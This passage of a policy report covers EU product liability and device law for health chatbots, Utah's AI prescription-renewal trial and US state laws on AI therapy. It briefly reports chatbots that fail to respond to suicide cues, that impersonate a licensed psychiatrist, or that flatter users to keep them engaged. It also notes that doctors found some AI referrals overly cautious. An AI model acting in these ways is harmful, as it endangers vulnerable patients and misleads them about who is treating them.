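A directive, unlike a regulation, needs national legislation before individuals can use it against a company. By late summer 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed this legislation, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve states had prepared drafts: Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were the furthest along and expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven others had taken only initial steps. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

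All 27 states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot apply the Directive itself against a private company. A claimant there could therefore be unable to rely on the new presumptions.

The new laws will also differ somewhat. Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which might make the complexity presumption easier to use. The Directive does not expressly allow states to vary this threshold, so courts may have to decide whether the wording is valid. Finland will keep its rule denying manufacturers the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge.

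### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, mainly to help people who had to prove fault. It included the presumption of causality that WHO later discussed. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement between the legislators, so it announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Opponents had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made it unnecessary.

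The Product Liability Directive does not completely replace national negligence law, because it mainly covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain. If a hospital carelessly used a sound symptom checker for children, contrary to the instructions, and this caused harm, the claim would fall under national negligence law and the patient would have no EU-wide presumption to rely on.

### The two chatbots compared

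| | Symptom checker sold for triage | General-purpose chatbot with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Class IIa or higher; a notified body assesses it before sale | Does not apply if the maker gives it no medical purpose |
| AI Act | High-risk duties from August 2028, or possibly December 2027 | Duties to identify itself as AI and mark its text; separate duties for the underlying model |
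| Product Liability Directive | Applies; a breach of device law can support a presumption of defect | Probably applies; the disclaimer does not exclude liability |

The person who followed the symptom checker's advice has several ways to build a case. Device law requires clinical evidence, so the start-up should have records of how well the product recognized asthma attacks in testing. If it never collected that evidence, the claimant can ask the court to presume a defect. The claimant may also be able to sue the developer of the language model as the maker of a defective component, which could matter if the start-up has no money. A certificate from a notified body would help the start-up show it had followed the rules, but would not by itself defeat the claim.

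The user of the general-purpose chatbot cannot base a claim on missing clinical evidence, because no law required the company to collect any. The claim would depend mostly on how safe the public can expect the chatbot to be and on the presumption for complex products. The company would reply that it told people in its terms not to use the chatbot for diagnosis. It might add that the user never mentioned being too breathless to finish a sentence. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but that would be harsh if the chatbot never asked about breathlessness.

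EU law therefore sets the strictest pre-sale requirements for the company that openly offers medical help. Product liability narrows the gap between the two companies, but it applies only after someone has been harmed, and the injured person has to bring the case.

### The dispute over double regulation

Device makers complain that the MDR and the AI Act make them do the same work twice. Both laws require risk management, quality management, technical documentation and monitoring after release. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, argued that the notified bodies that already assess medical devices should check the AI requirements as part of the same assessment.

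In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that went further. It would have moved medical devices and other products from Section A of Annex I to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026). Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, whose own safety laws are supposed to incorporate equivalent requirements later.

MedTech Europe welcomed this position and said it left patient safeguards intact. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) had warned before the vote that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties that go with it. The group, which campaigns on access to medicines and patient safety, did not accept that copying the requirements into device law would close the gap. Its objection is strong on timing, because a duty that depends on a future legal act protects no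 one until that act exists.

The industry's complaint about paperwork is reasonable, but the MDR and the AI Act overlap only partly. The MDR has no detailed rules on training data and does not require a chatbot to keep logs. The European Parliament and Council took a similar view in the final Omnibus, which describes the AI Act as complementing product laws by addressing risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. They moved only machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. As a concession to manufacturers, they required the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because device law already gives equal or better protection.

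That compromise may not last. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed a wider reform of device law, which would also move medical devices to Section B. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act to impose them. After the Omnibus deal, Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) predicted that this reform would become the main forum for the dispute.

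Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. TÜV-Verband's members have a commercial interest in assessments, but Health Action International, which does not, raised much the same concern about the AI Act.

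Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, must also agree before the reform becomes law. Until then, medical devices stay in Section A, and the start-up should prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties.

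## Licensing an AI as a clinician: Utah's prescription-renewal trial

Device law and product liability law treat a health chatbot as a product. Some scholars would regulate it more like a practitioner, with exams, supervised practice and a licence that a board can take away. Utah has gone some way in this direction by letting the company Doctronic test an AI system that renews prescriptions.

### The proposals

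David Blumenthal, a former US coordinator for health information technology, and Bakul Patel, who led the FDA's digital health work before joining Google, argued in *NEJM AI* in 2024 for regulating open-ended, changing models more like clinicians. They thought device rules were better suited to software with a fixed task.

Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) developed the idea in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Their main concern was how broadly language models were being used. The FDA had cleared over 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, but doctors were already using language models to support diagnosis and treatment in general.

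Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a scheme in which "digital boards" would handle complaints about licensed AI systems. A board could put a system on probation, demand a corrected version, or suspend or revoke its licence. It would also keep a public database of the models it had disciplined.

In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a researcher named Bergman explained how a licence might work for an AI system in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors:

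1. The system passes all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and any relevant specialty exams, with scores at or above the median for recent human candidates.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, and clinicians review its cases, as they do for a doctor in residency.
3. It receives a licence for defined tasks in that clinic. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.
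4. It has to renew the licence every year or two, with monitoring in between.

The exam is the least useful of these steps, because Bean and colleagues found that exam scores did not predict how well people fared with a chatbot. Supervised practice would be more informative. The FDA's competency-based approach draws on both ideas, but the FDA would still be authorizing a device.

An editorial in the same journal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and raised the practical problems of deciding who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise.

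### The agreement with Doctronic

Utah allowed the trial through a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which relaxes state rules for one product for a limited time, rather than by issuing a licence. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can sign these agreements only with the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For this trial, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

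The contract is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", all three parties signed it in October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026. It lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

A patient in rural Utah who is about to run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, can request a renewal on Doctronic's website by proving their identity and photographing the pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the software finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the pharmacy a 30-, 60- or 90-day prescription marked as coming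 from an AI system. It cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

The system must pass the case to a doctor if the database shows a more recent prescription, if information conflicts, or if the case is complex, raises safety concerns or falls outside clinical guidelines. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

The original drug list has 192 entries, including statins, inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion seems inconsistent with the list, which includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for thyroid disease. The same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin.

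Doctors review the system's decisions in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a commentary by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the first threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the agreement sets it at 250 patients overall. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals in a sample of only 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

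The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but doesn't set a pass mark. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

### The rules Utah waived

In the main waiver, the Division promised not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence when it authorizes renewals, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The Division also relaxed some telehealth rules, so the software does not have to give patients their medical records.

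The Division also will not discipline Doctronic's doctors for relying on the software if their only role is to be the named prescriber and they have no direct contact with the patient. In the third phase, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never looked at the case.

Other laws, including privacy law, still apply, and injured patients can sue. Doctronic may not sell users' data or use it for advertising, even in anonymized form. Before handling a request, it must tell users that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use their data, and how to complain to the state.

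Each month, Doctronic must report how many requests the system accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints. It must also report harm from a renewal if it learns of any, and its final report must cover injuries and lawsuits. If the company breaks the terms and has no adequate plan to fix the breach, the agreement ends and the Division can enforce the ordinary rules again. The state can also cancel at any time for any reason. But the state's use of these powers depends heavily on what Doctronic finds out and reports.

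The agreement does not require anyone to carry malpractice insurance. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But the Office found that Doctronic's terms of service included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A patient bound by those terms would get little benefit from the insurance. In May 2026 the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

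### Performance so far

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Its AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's in 36.1% of those cases. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that the company's own scientists wrote the study and that nobody had independently reviewed it. The study also provides little evidence about whether the AI would notice that a patient should stop taking an old drug, because diagnosing a new complaint is a different skill.

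Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months, when doctors still reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

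The 97% figure is generous because a second opinion could reverse a doctor's objection to a renewal but not an approval. Even so, neither doctor agreed with about three in 100 recommendations. Neither agreement figure would meet the standard Utah set for Legion, if the state measured agreement in the same way. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on information the AI had gathered, so they might not notice if it failed to ask a question. The Office has started an independent review.

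About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and the doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside security testers found potential vulnerabilities to users who deliberately try to manipulate the system. The Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and noted hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

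The trial was still in its first phase seven months after launch. On 1 December 2026, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the trial as ongoing, so the state has presumably extended the original 12-month term.

### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system had gone live. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the program immediately. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment, because a patient can otherwise stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine also involves "judgment, context, and accountability".

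The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials refused to suspend the trial, because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They said that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. They have since set up a working group with the board.

This answered the complaint about the first phase but not the one about the third. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote in June that agreement between the AI and doctors does not by itself show that the system is safe to use alone. It opposed autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence on matters such as missed problems and wrongly denied refills. A pharmacist objected in Drug Topics (2026) that the system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist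 can.

The Office's best reply is that ordinary practice is often no more careful. Doctors commonly approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. Patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking the drug. But the Office conceded that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and that a patient's history matters most in long-term illnesses, the kind Doctronic's system handles.

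Critics wanted Doctronic to consult patients' full medical records. The Office decided not to require this, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and document why any patients declined.

The Office did propose removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring screening questions about bleeding before each refill of three drugs that prevent clots. Patients on those three drugs would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. By July the state had removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. The removals suggest that the oversight works to some extent and that the original list was too broad.

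Michelle Mello of Stanford considered most of the drugs low-risk but warned of scope creep. Utah has since gone beyond renewals. In October 2026, it approved a trial in which Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported that this was one of three new trials that could eventually lead to care without human review.

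### Can a state permit this?

A state's decision not to enforce its own laws cannot waive federal ones. The agreement leaves federal law untouched and makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permits. The company's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Perrone reported that some experts think the AI now falls under the FDA's authority, and that the executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

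In the first phase, Doctronic could argue that its software only advises a doctor and so might qualify for the clinical decision support exclusion. That argument fails once the software sends prescriptions to pharmacies without prior review. The FDA may well choose not to intervene, since it has signalled that it favors light regulation, but a later administration could reverse that policy.

Federal law also restricts prescribing to licensed practitioners. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI system qualify as one if both a state had authorized it to prescribe and the FDA had cleared or approved it. David Schweikert introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in January 2025, and it went to committee. It has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

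### Who would be responsible

A licence could settle in advance who is responsible when a product makes a bad decision about a particular patient, which device approval does not do. Medical Dialogues explains that under the proposal by Bressman and colleagues, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for restricted or high-risk functions. Developers would be liable, including for malpractice, where a system has some autonomy in lower-risk work. A board could also withdraw a licence after a pattern of bad decisions, even if the product still matched its approved specifications.

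Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. The institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) defines liability and insurance requirements, but it also requires a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. The institute presents the supermajority requirement as protection against doctors defending their income. The requirement would also make it harder for a board to respond to a safety problem.

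Utah's own draft legislation is tougher on companies. On 24 November 2026 the Office published a proposal for the 2027 session that would keep autonomous clinical AI under temporary state agreements, which could not waive malpractice liability. According to Nonalgorithmic, anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician's review would be liable as a health care provider, including the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them.

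The draft also defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's assessment of the specific output before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards would not count, so the second and third phases of Doctronic's trial would not meet the definition. The proposal has no bill number yet, and the Office is still asking for comments.

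## State bans on AI therapy

Several states have used their control over professional licences to keep AI out of psychotherapy, whereas Utah used the same power to let an AI system renew prescriptions. Nevada and Illinois passed laws restricting AI in psychotherapy in the summer of 2025, and Tennessee, Maine, Colorado, Vermont and Rhode Island followed in 2026.

### The Illinois act

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law in August 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state, including through "Internet-based artificial intelligence". A company that sells an AI therapist there breaks the law even if it tells users that the therapist is software.

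The act also bars therapists from letting an AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect emotions or mental states, or engage in any therapeutic communication with a client. An AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The act's definition of therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, so a practice cannot have a chatbot comfort its clients between sessions.

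Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and messages about practical arrangements. They may also use it to prepare notes, look for trends in anonymized data, or find outside services for a client. If they record or transcribe a session for such work, they must first tell the client in writing that they will use AI and why, and get the client's written consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The therapist remains fully responsible for the AI's use of data and for whatever it produces, including any errors, which is hard on therapists who cannot inspect the software.

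The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The act gives injured clients no private right of action, so they would have to sue under other law.

These duties are enforceable, but how far the ban extends is unclear. The act defines therapy to include any service provided to "improve" someone's mental health, which read literally could cover ChatGPT when it talks someone through a panic attack. OpenAI could respond that the act exempts publicly available self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and a court would then have to decide whether a chatbot is self-help material. The act's definition of a licensed professional also leaves out physicians, so the limits on therapists' use of AI apparently do not bind psychiatrists.

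### Seven laws with different rules

Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, put all seven states on one list. Their statutes differ considerably:

| State and start date | Main duty | Main exemptions | Enforcer | Penalty | Private right of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, July 2025 | Do not offer an AI programmed specifically for mental health care, or claim that an AI can provide it | Self-help products that do not claim to be professional care | State health division; licensing boards | Up to $15,000 per violation | None stated |
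| Illinois, August 2025 | Do not offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Self-help, peer support, religious counselling | Professional regulation department | Up to $10,000 per violation | None stated |
| Vermont, June 2026 | Do not offer mental health services unless a professional provides them | Approved research; FDA-authorized products that a professional prescribes or recommends | Attorney General; licensing authorities | Those in the consumer protection act | Yes |
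| Rhode Island, June 2026 | Same as Illinois | Same as Illinois, plus research and FDA-cleared tools | State health office | None stated, except for breaches of confidentiality | None stated |
| Tennessee, July 2026 | Do not present an AI as a qualified mental health professional | Products that make no such claim fall outside the law | Attorney General | $5,000 per violation | Yes |
| Maine, July 2026 | Do not offer therapy through an AI unless a licensed professional provides it | Approved research; tools that federal health authorities have authorized | Attorney General; licensing boards | Those in the unfair trade practices act | Possibly, for some buyers |
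| Colorado, August 2026 | Therapists must not leave therapy to an AI; nobody may present an AI as equivalent to a therapist | Wellness tools with a disclaimer; research; training | Licensing boards; consumer protection authorities | Professional discipline; no fine stated | None stated |

Tennessee's law is the narrowest. According to LexBlog (2026), it takes up less than a page and forbids developers and deployers to advertise an AI system as a qualified mental health professional or as able to act as one. A company can therefore offer the same conversations that Illinois forbids, as long as it describes them differently. California similarly bans implying that an AI holds a health care licence. The $5,000 figure is from BillTrack50's (2026) summary of the bill. For a large company, the private right of action may be the greater risk, because it doesn't depend on a state official deciding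 to act.

Nevada regulates both how companies design AI systems and what they claim about them. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies from offering an AI system that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies also may not suggest that a system can provide such care, or call it a therapist, counselor or doctor. ChatGPT falls outside the first rule because OpenAI did not program it specifically for therapy. It could fall under the second if OpenAI knowingly had it introduce itself as a therapist.

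Nevada is stricter than Illinois with professionals, allowing them to use AI only for administrative tasks and requiring them to check any notes or reports it produces. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of counselors, psychologists and social workers. The state must also publish recommended practices for people who turn to AI in distress, a requirement that deals more directly with what people already do than any other part of the seven laws. These practices may include advice on when to see a professional.

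The list's description of Colorado as a state with a ban is the most doubtful. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* restricts therapists, who may let an AI communicate with a client only while they take part in the conversation themselves, so reading the transcript afterwards is not enough. The bill does not directly forbid a company to offer an AI therapy chatbot, although Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) also reports that the state prohibits them.

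Colorado bars everyone else from implying, through advertising, interfaces or outputs, that an AI system provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist. They also may not lead users to believe that their data has protection comparable to a therapist's duty of confidentiality. Because the rule covers outputs and does not require the company to have known about them, it could apply to a general-purpose chatbot that assures a user that everything they say stays private.

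### Exemptions for research and authorized devices

The Illinois act has no exemption for research. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College who develops a therapy chatbot, complained that the act gave developers no clear way to show that an app was safe and effective. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed an exemption for academic medical centers that would require ethics review, live monitoring for crises and a public register of studies. The AI could only supplement a professional's services, so researchers could not test a chatbot as someone's only treatment.

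Four of the 2026 laws are less restrictive. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) exempts studies that a review board has approved. It also lets mental health professionals use HIPAA-compliant AI tools, including FDA-authorized products that they prescribe or recommend, if the professionals review and approve the services. Maine exempts approved research, as well as tools authorized by the US health department or the federal agency that runs Medicare, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Maine*.

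Colorado also exempts FDA-authorized products, but only those that do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders. A chatbot FDA-authorized to treat depression would not qualify. This seems backwards, because it excludes the products with the strongest evidence requirements.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) copies much of the Illinois text but allows more supervised use. A therapist may let an AI communicate with a patient if they have an established relationship and the patient consents. Illinois makes the therapist responsible for everything, while Rhode Island makes the therapist responsible for clinical judgement and reasonable oversight, but not for the vendor's design, algorithms or outputs. This is fairer to therapists, but the act does not make the vendor liable in their place.

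Rhode Island's ban is also the hardest to enforce. The state health office can investigate any violation, but the act attaches penalties only to breaches of confidentiality. Orrick's *Rhode Island* suggests that an injunction or the loss of a licence is likely to be available, but app companies don't hold therapists' licences. The act took effect when it passed, on 22 June 2026 according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026), though some reports give the start date as January 2027, when a separate state law on AI companions begins.

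Vermont's and Maine's bans have stronger enforcement provisions because a violation can count as a breach of general consumer law. Vermont gives private parties the same rights to sue as they have under its consumer protection act. Maine's unfair trade practices act lets people sue if they bought something and lost money or property, which may not help users of free apps. Vermont's definition of mental health services may have a gap because it refers to therapeutic communications "and" therapeutic decisions, and defines the latter as final determinations about diagnosis or treatment. A company could argue that its chatbot communicates with people but doesn't make those determinations.

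### Utah's conditions for mental health chatbots

Utah allows AI therapy, which Illinois forbids. Utah's law took effect on 7 May 2025. It covers generative AI chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. The reasonable-person test makes it harder for suppliers to escape the law with a disclaimer.

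According to Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health*, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the user can access its features and whenever the user asks. The supplier may not sell or share identifiable health information or what users type, except in narrow cases, such as sending information to a health care provider with the user's consent. Recipients who help run the product must follow HIPAA's rules even if HIPAA would not otherwise bind them. The chatbot must label advertisements, and the supplier may not target them using what the user types.

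The chatbot must also repeat the disclosure if the user has been away for a week (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map*). The state's consumer protection division can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can impose penalties of up to $5,000.

Suppliers can also gain a legal defence by documenting how they developed the model and filing a safety policy with the state. According to Manatt, the policy must show, among other things, that a licensed therapist took part in development and review and that the supplier puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit. Lopopolo says the defence protects suppliers against claims of practising therapy without a licence.

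This gives a careful company a way to operate that Illinois does not offer. But a company can write a good policy even if its chatbot doesn't help anyone. Vermont's and Maine's exemptions require something closer to clinical evidence, but they also keep untested products from people who might benefit from them.

### Therabot and the evidence of harm

The best evidence for AI therapy comes from Therabot, which Jacobson's laboratory trained on good therapeutic responses that the team wrote. The team published the first known randomized trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. The researchers assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, to Therabot (106 people) or a waiting list (104). The Therabot group had four weeks of treatment, and the team measured symptoms again after eight weeks.

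Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Among users at risk of an eating disorder, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These figures are changes within the Therabot group. Some people on a waiting list also get better, but Therabot users improved significantly more. They also rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a therapist.

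The trial's comparison group received no treatment, so the trial does not establish that AI therapy works as well as a human therapist. A person also monitored every interaction and stepped in if Therabot's response was harmful or had no basis in evidence, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday in September 2025. A company that sells an unmonitored app therefore cannot claim these results for its own product. Jacobson called for larger studies and thought the field was moving with too little caution.

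The harms are well documented, though nobody knows how common they are. When Amy Kuhn introduced Maine's bill in February 2026, she described a test in which researchers told a therapy chatbot that they had just lost their job and asked about tall bridges in New York. The chatbot gave the bridges' heights and did not respond to the suggestion of suicide (Kuhn (2026), in *Testimony of Representative Amy D. Kuhn introducing LD 2082*). Newsday mentions lawsuits over users who lost touch with reality or killed themselves after talking to general-purpose chatbots. The lawsuits don't prove that the chatbots were the cause, but many apps are designed to keep people engaged and support whatever they say, whereas a therapist would sometimes challenge them.

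Newer models probably do better with obvious emergencies, whose urgency they rarely underestimated in the psychiatric triage test. But each case was a single message, so the test provides little evidence about whether a chatbot reinforces a delusion over weeks of conversation.

### The FDA's advisers

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had yet authorized. The agency described a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, then asked how the risks would change if people could get it without a prescription, if it also made diagnoses, or if children used it.

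The advisers thought such devices could widen access to care, but worried that a chatbot might miss or worsen suicidal thinking. They wanted good clinical evidence, monitoring after release and a way to bring in a human when someone was in danger. They were more concerned about use without a prescription and use by children. Their advice does not bind the FDA, but it supports Vermont's choice to require a professional's involvement even for an authorized product. The exemptions for authorized products will be of little use to app companies until the FDA authorizes some.

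### Does banning Ash send people to ChatGPT?

Ash is an app that its maker describes as "an AI built for mental health and emotional support". After the Illinois act passed, the company blocked users in the state. In a message to them, it urged them to email their legislators and argued that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

The complaint has some force, since many people already use chatbots for this purpose. DHInsights' *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation* (2026) reports that about 16% of people, and more than a quarter of those aged 18 to 29, have used a consumer AI tool for information about their mental health. In a Harvard survey, about one in five people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health, 60% more than a year earlier, and most had told no adult. Nearly half of Americans live in areas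 short of mental health workers. People in Illinois who cannot use Ash can still use ChatGPT.

Companies can also relabel a product without changing it. Earkick's website called its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" until September 2025, when the company changed the description to "chatbot for self care". Earkick did not block users in Illinois, and its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, found much of the law "very muddy". Device law creates the same incentive, because a company can gain by disclaiming a medical purpose.

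Illinois's regulator, Mario Treto Jr., answered that the law was meant to ensure that only licensed therapists do therapy. He said the work requires empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility that AI cannot truly replicate. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills on behalf of social workers, rejected the idea that people with serious problems should get a bot because there are too few therapists. Kuhn accepted that some people cannot find or afford a therapist, but argued that someone in crisis in the middle of the night would do better to call 988, the national crisis line.

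Kuhn is right about emergencies, but her answer is less convincing for someone with moderate anxiety who faces a long wait for regular help, because a crisis line doesn't provide ongoing treatment. None of these replies really deals with ChatGPT, though Treto's argument would apply to it as much as to Ash.

However, the objection depends on Ash being safer or more effective than ChatGPT, and being built for mental health does not establish that. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association thought that chatbots with a scientific basis, expert input and human monitoring could help people before they reach a crisis, but said in 2025 that the commercial market did not offer them. If that is still true, Illinois residents have lost less from the ban than the company suggests. They will lose more if better products appear and the state still has no way to allow them. The Reason Foundation's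 *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* makes this argument about Nevada, warning that residents could miss out on a new form of safe and effective treatment.

States can also regulate what a chatbot does, regardless of what its maker calls it. New York requires AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to a crisis service, and its attorney general can seek $15,000 a day from operators that do not comply. The law applies only to systems that simulate a continuing relationship, but a similar duty could be extended to all chatbots, which would protect people who never download a therapy app.

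Older licensing laws can also apply to general chatbots. In May 2026 Pennsylvania, which has no statute on AI therapy, sued Character.AI for the unauthorized practice of medicine, which means diagnosing or treating people without the required licence. Lopopolo reports that an investigator posing as a patient met a chatbot character called Emilie, which presented itself as a psychiatrist, gave an invalid licence number and offered to assess whether medication might help. Licensing laws suit such blatant impersonation, but they would be much harder to use against a chatbot that gives the same advice without claiming to be a doctor.

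### Have federal efforts to override state AI laws reached these statutes?

In spring 2025 a federal budget bill included a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models for ten years. It could have suspended the Utah and Nevada laws almost as soon as they began. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision before the bill passed. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

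Neither appears to have displaced any of the therapy laws. All five of the 2026 statutes passed after the order. DHInsights reported in August 2026 that there was still no definitive federal action, and Ruder listed all seven states in November. The laws may be harder to challenge than rules on how companies build AI models, because most of them rely on the states' long-standing power to license health professionals. Congress could still override them.

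A free-speech challenge under the First Amendment may be a more immediate danger to these laws. Kuhn warned her colleagues that no court had tested restrictions on therapy apps on those grounds. Tennessee's law should be the easiest to defend, since the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising. Illinois would have to justify forbidding the conversation itself, and a company could point out that the state allows a self-help book to give the same advice.

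## California's rules on telling patients that AI is involved

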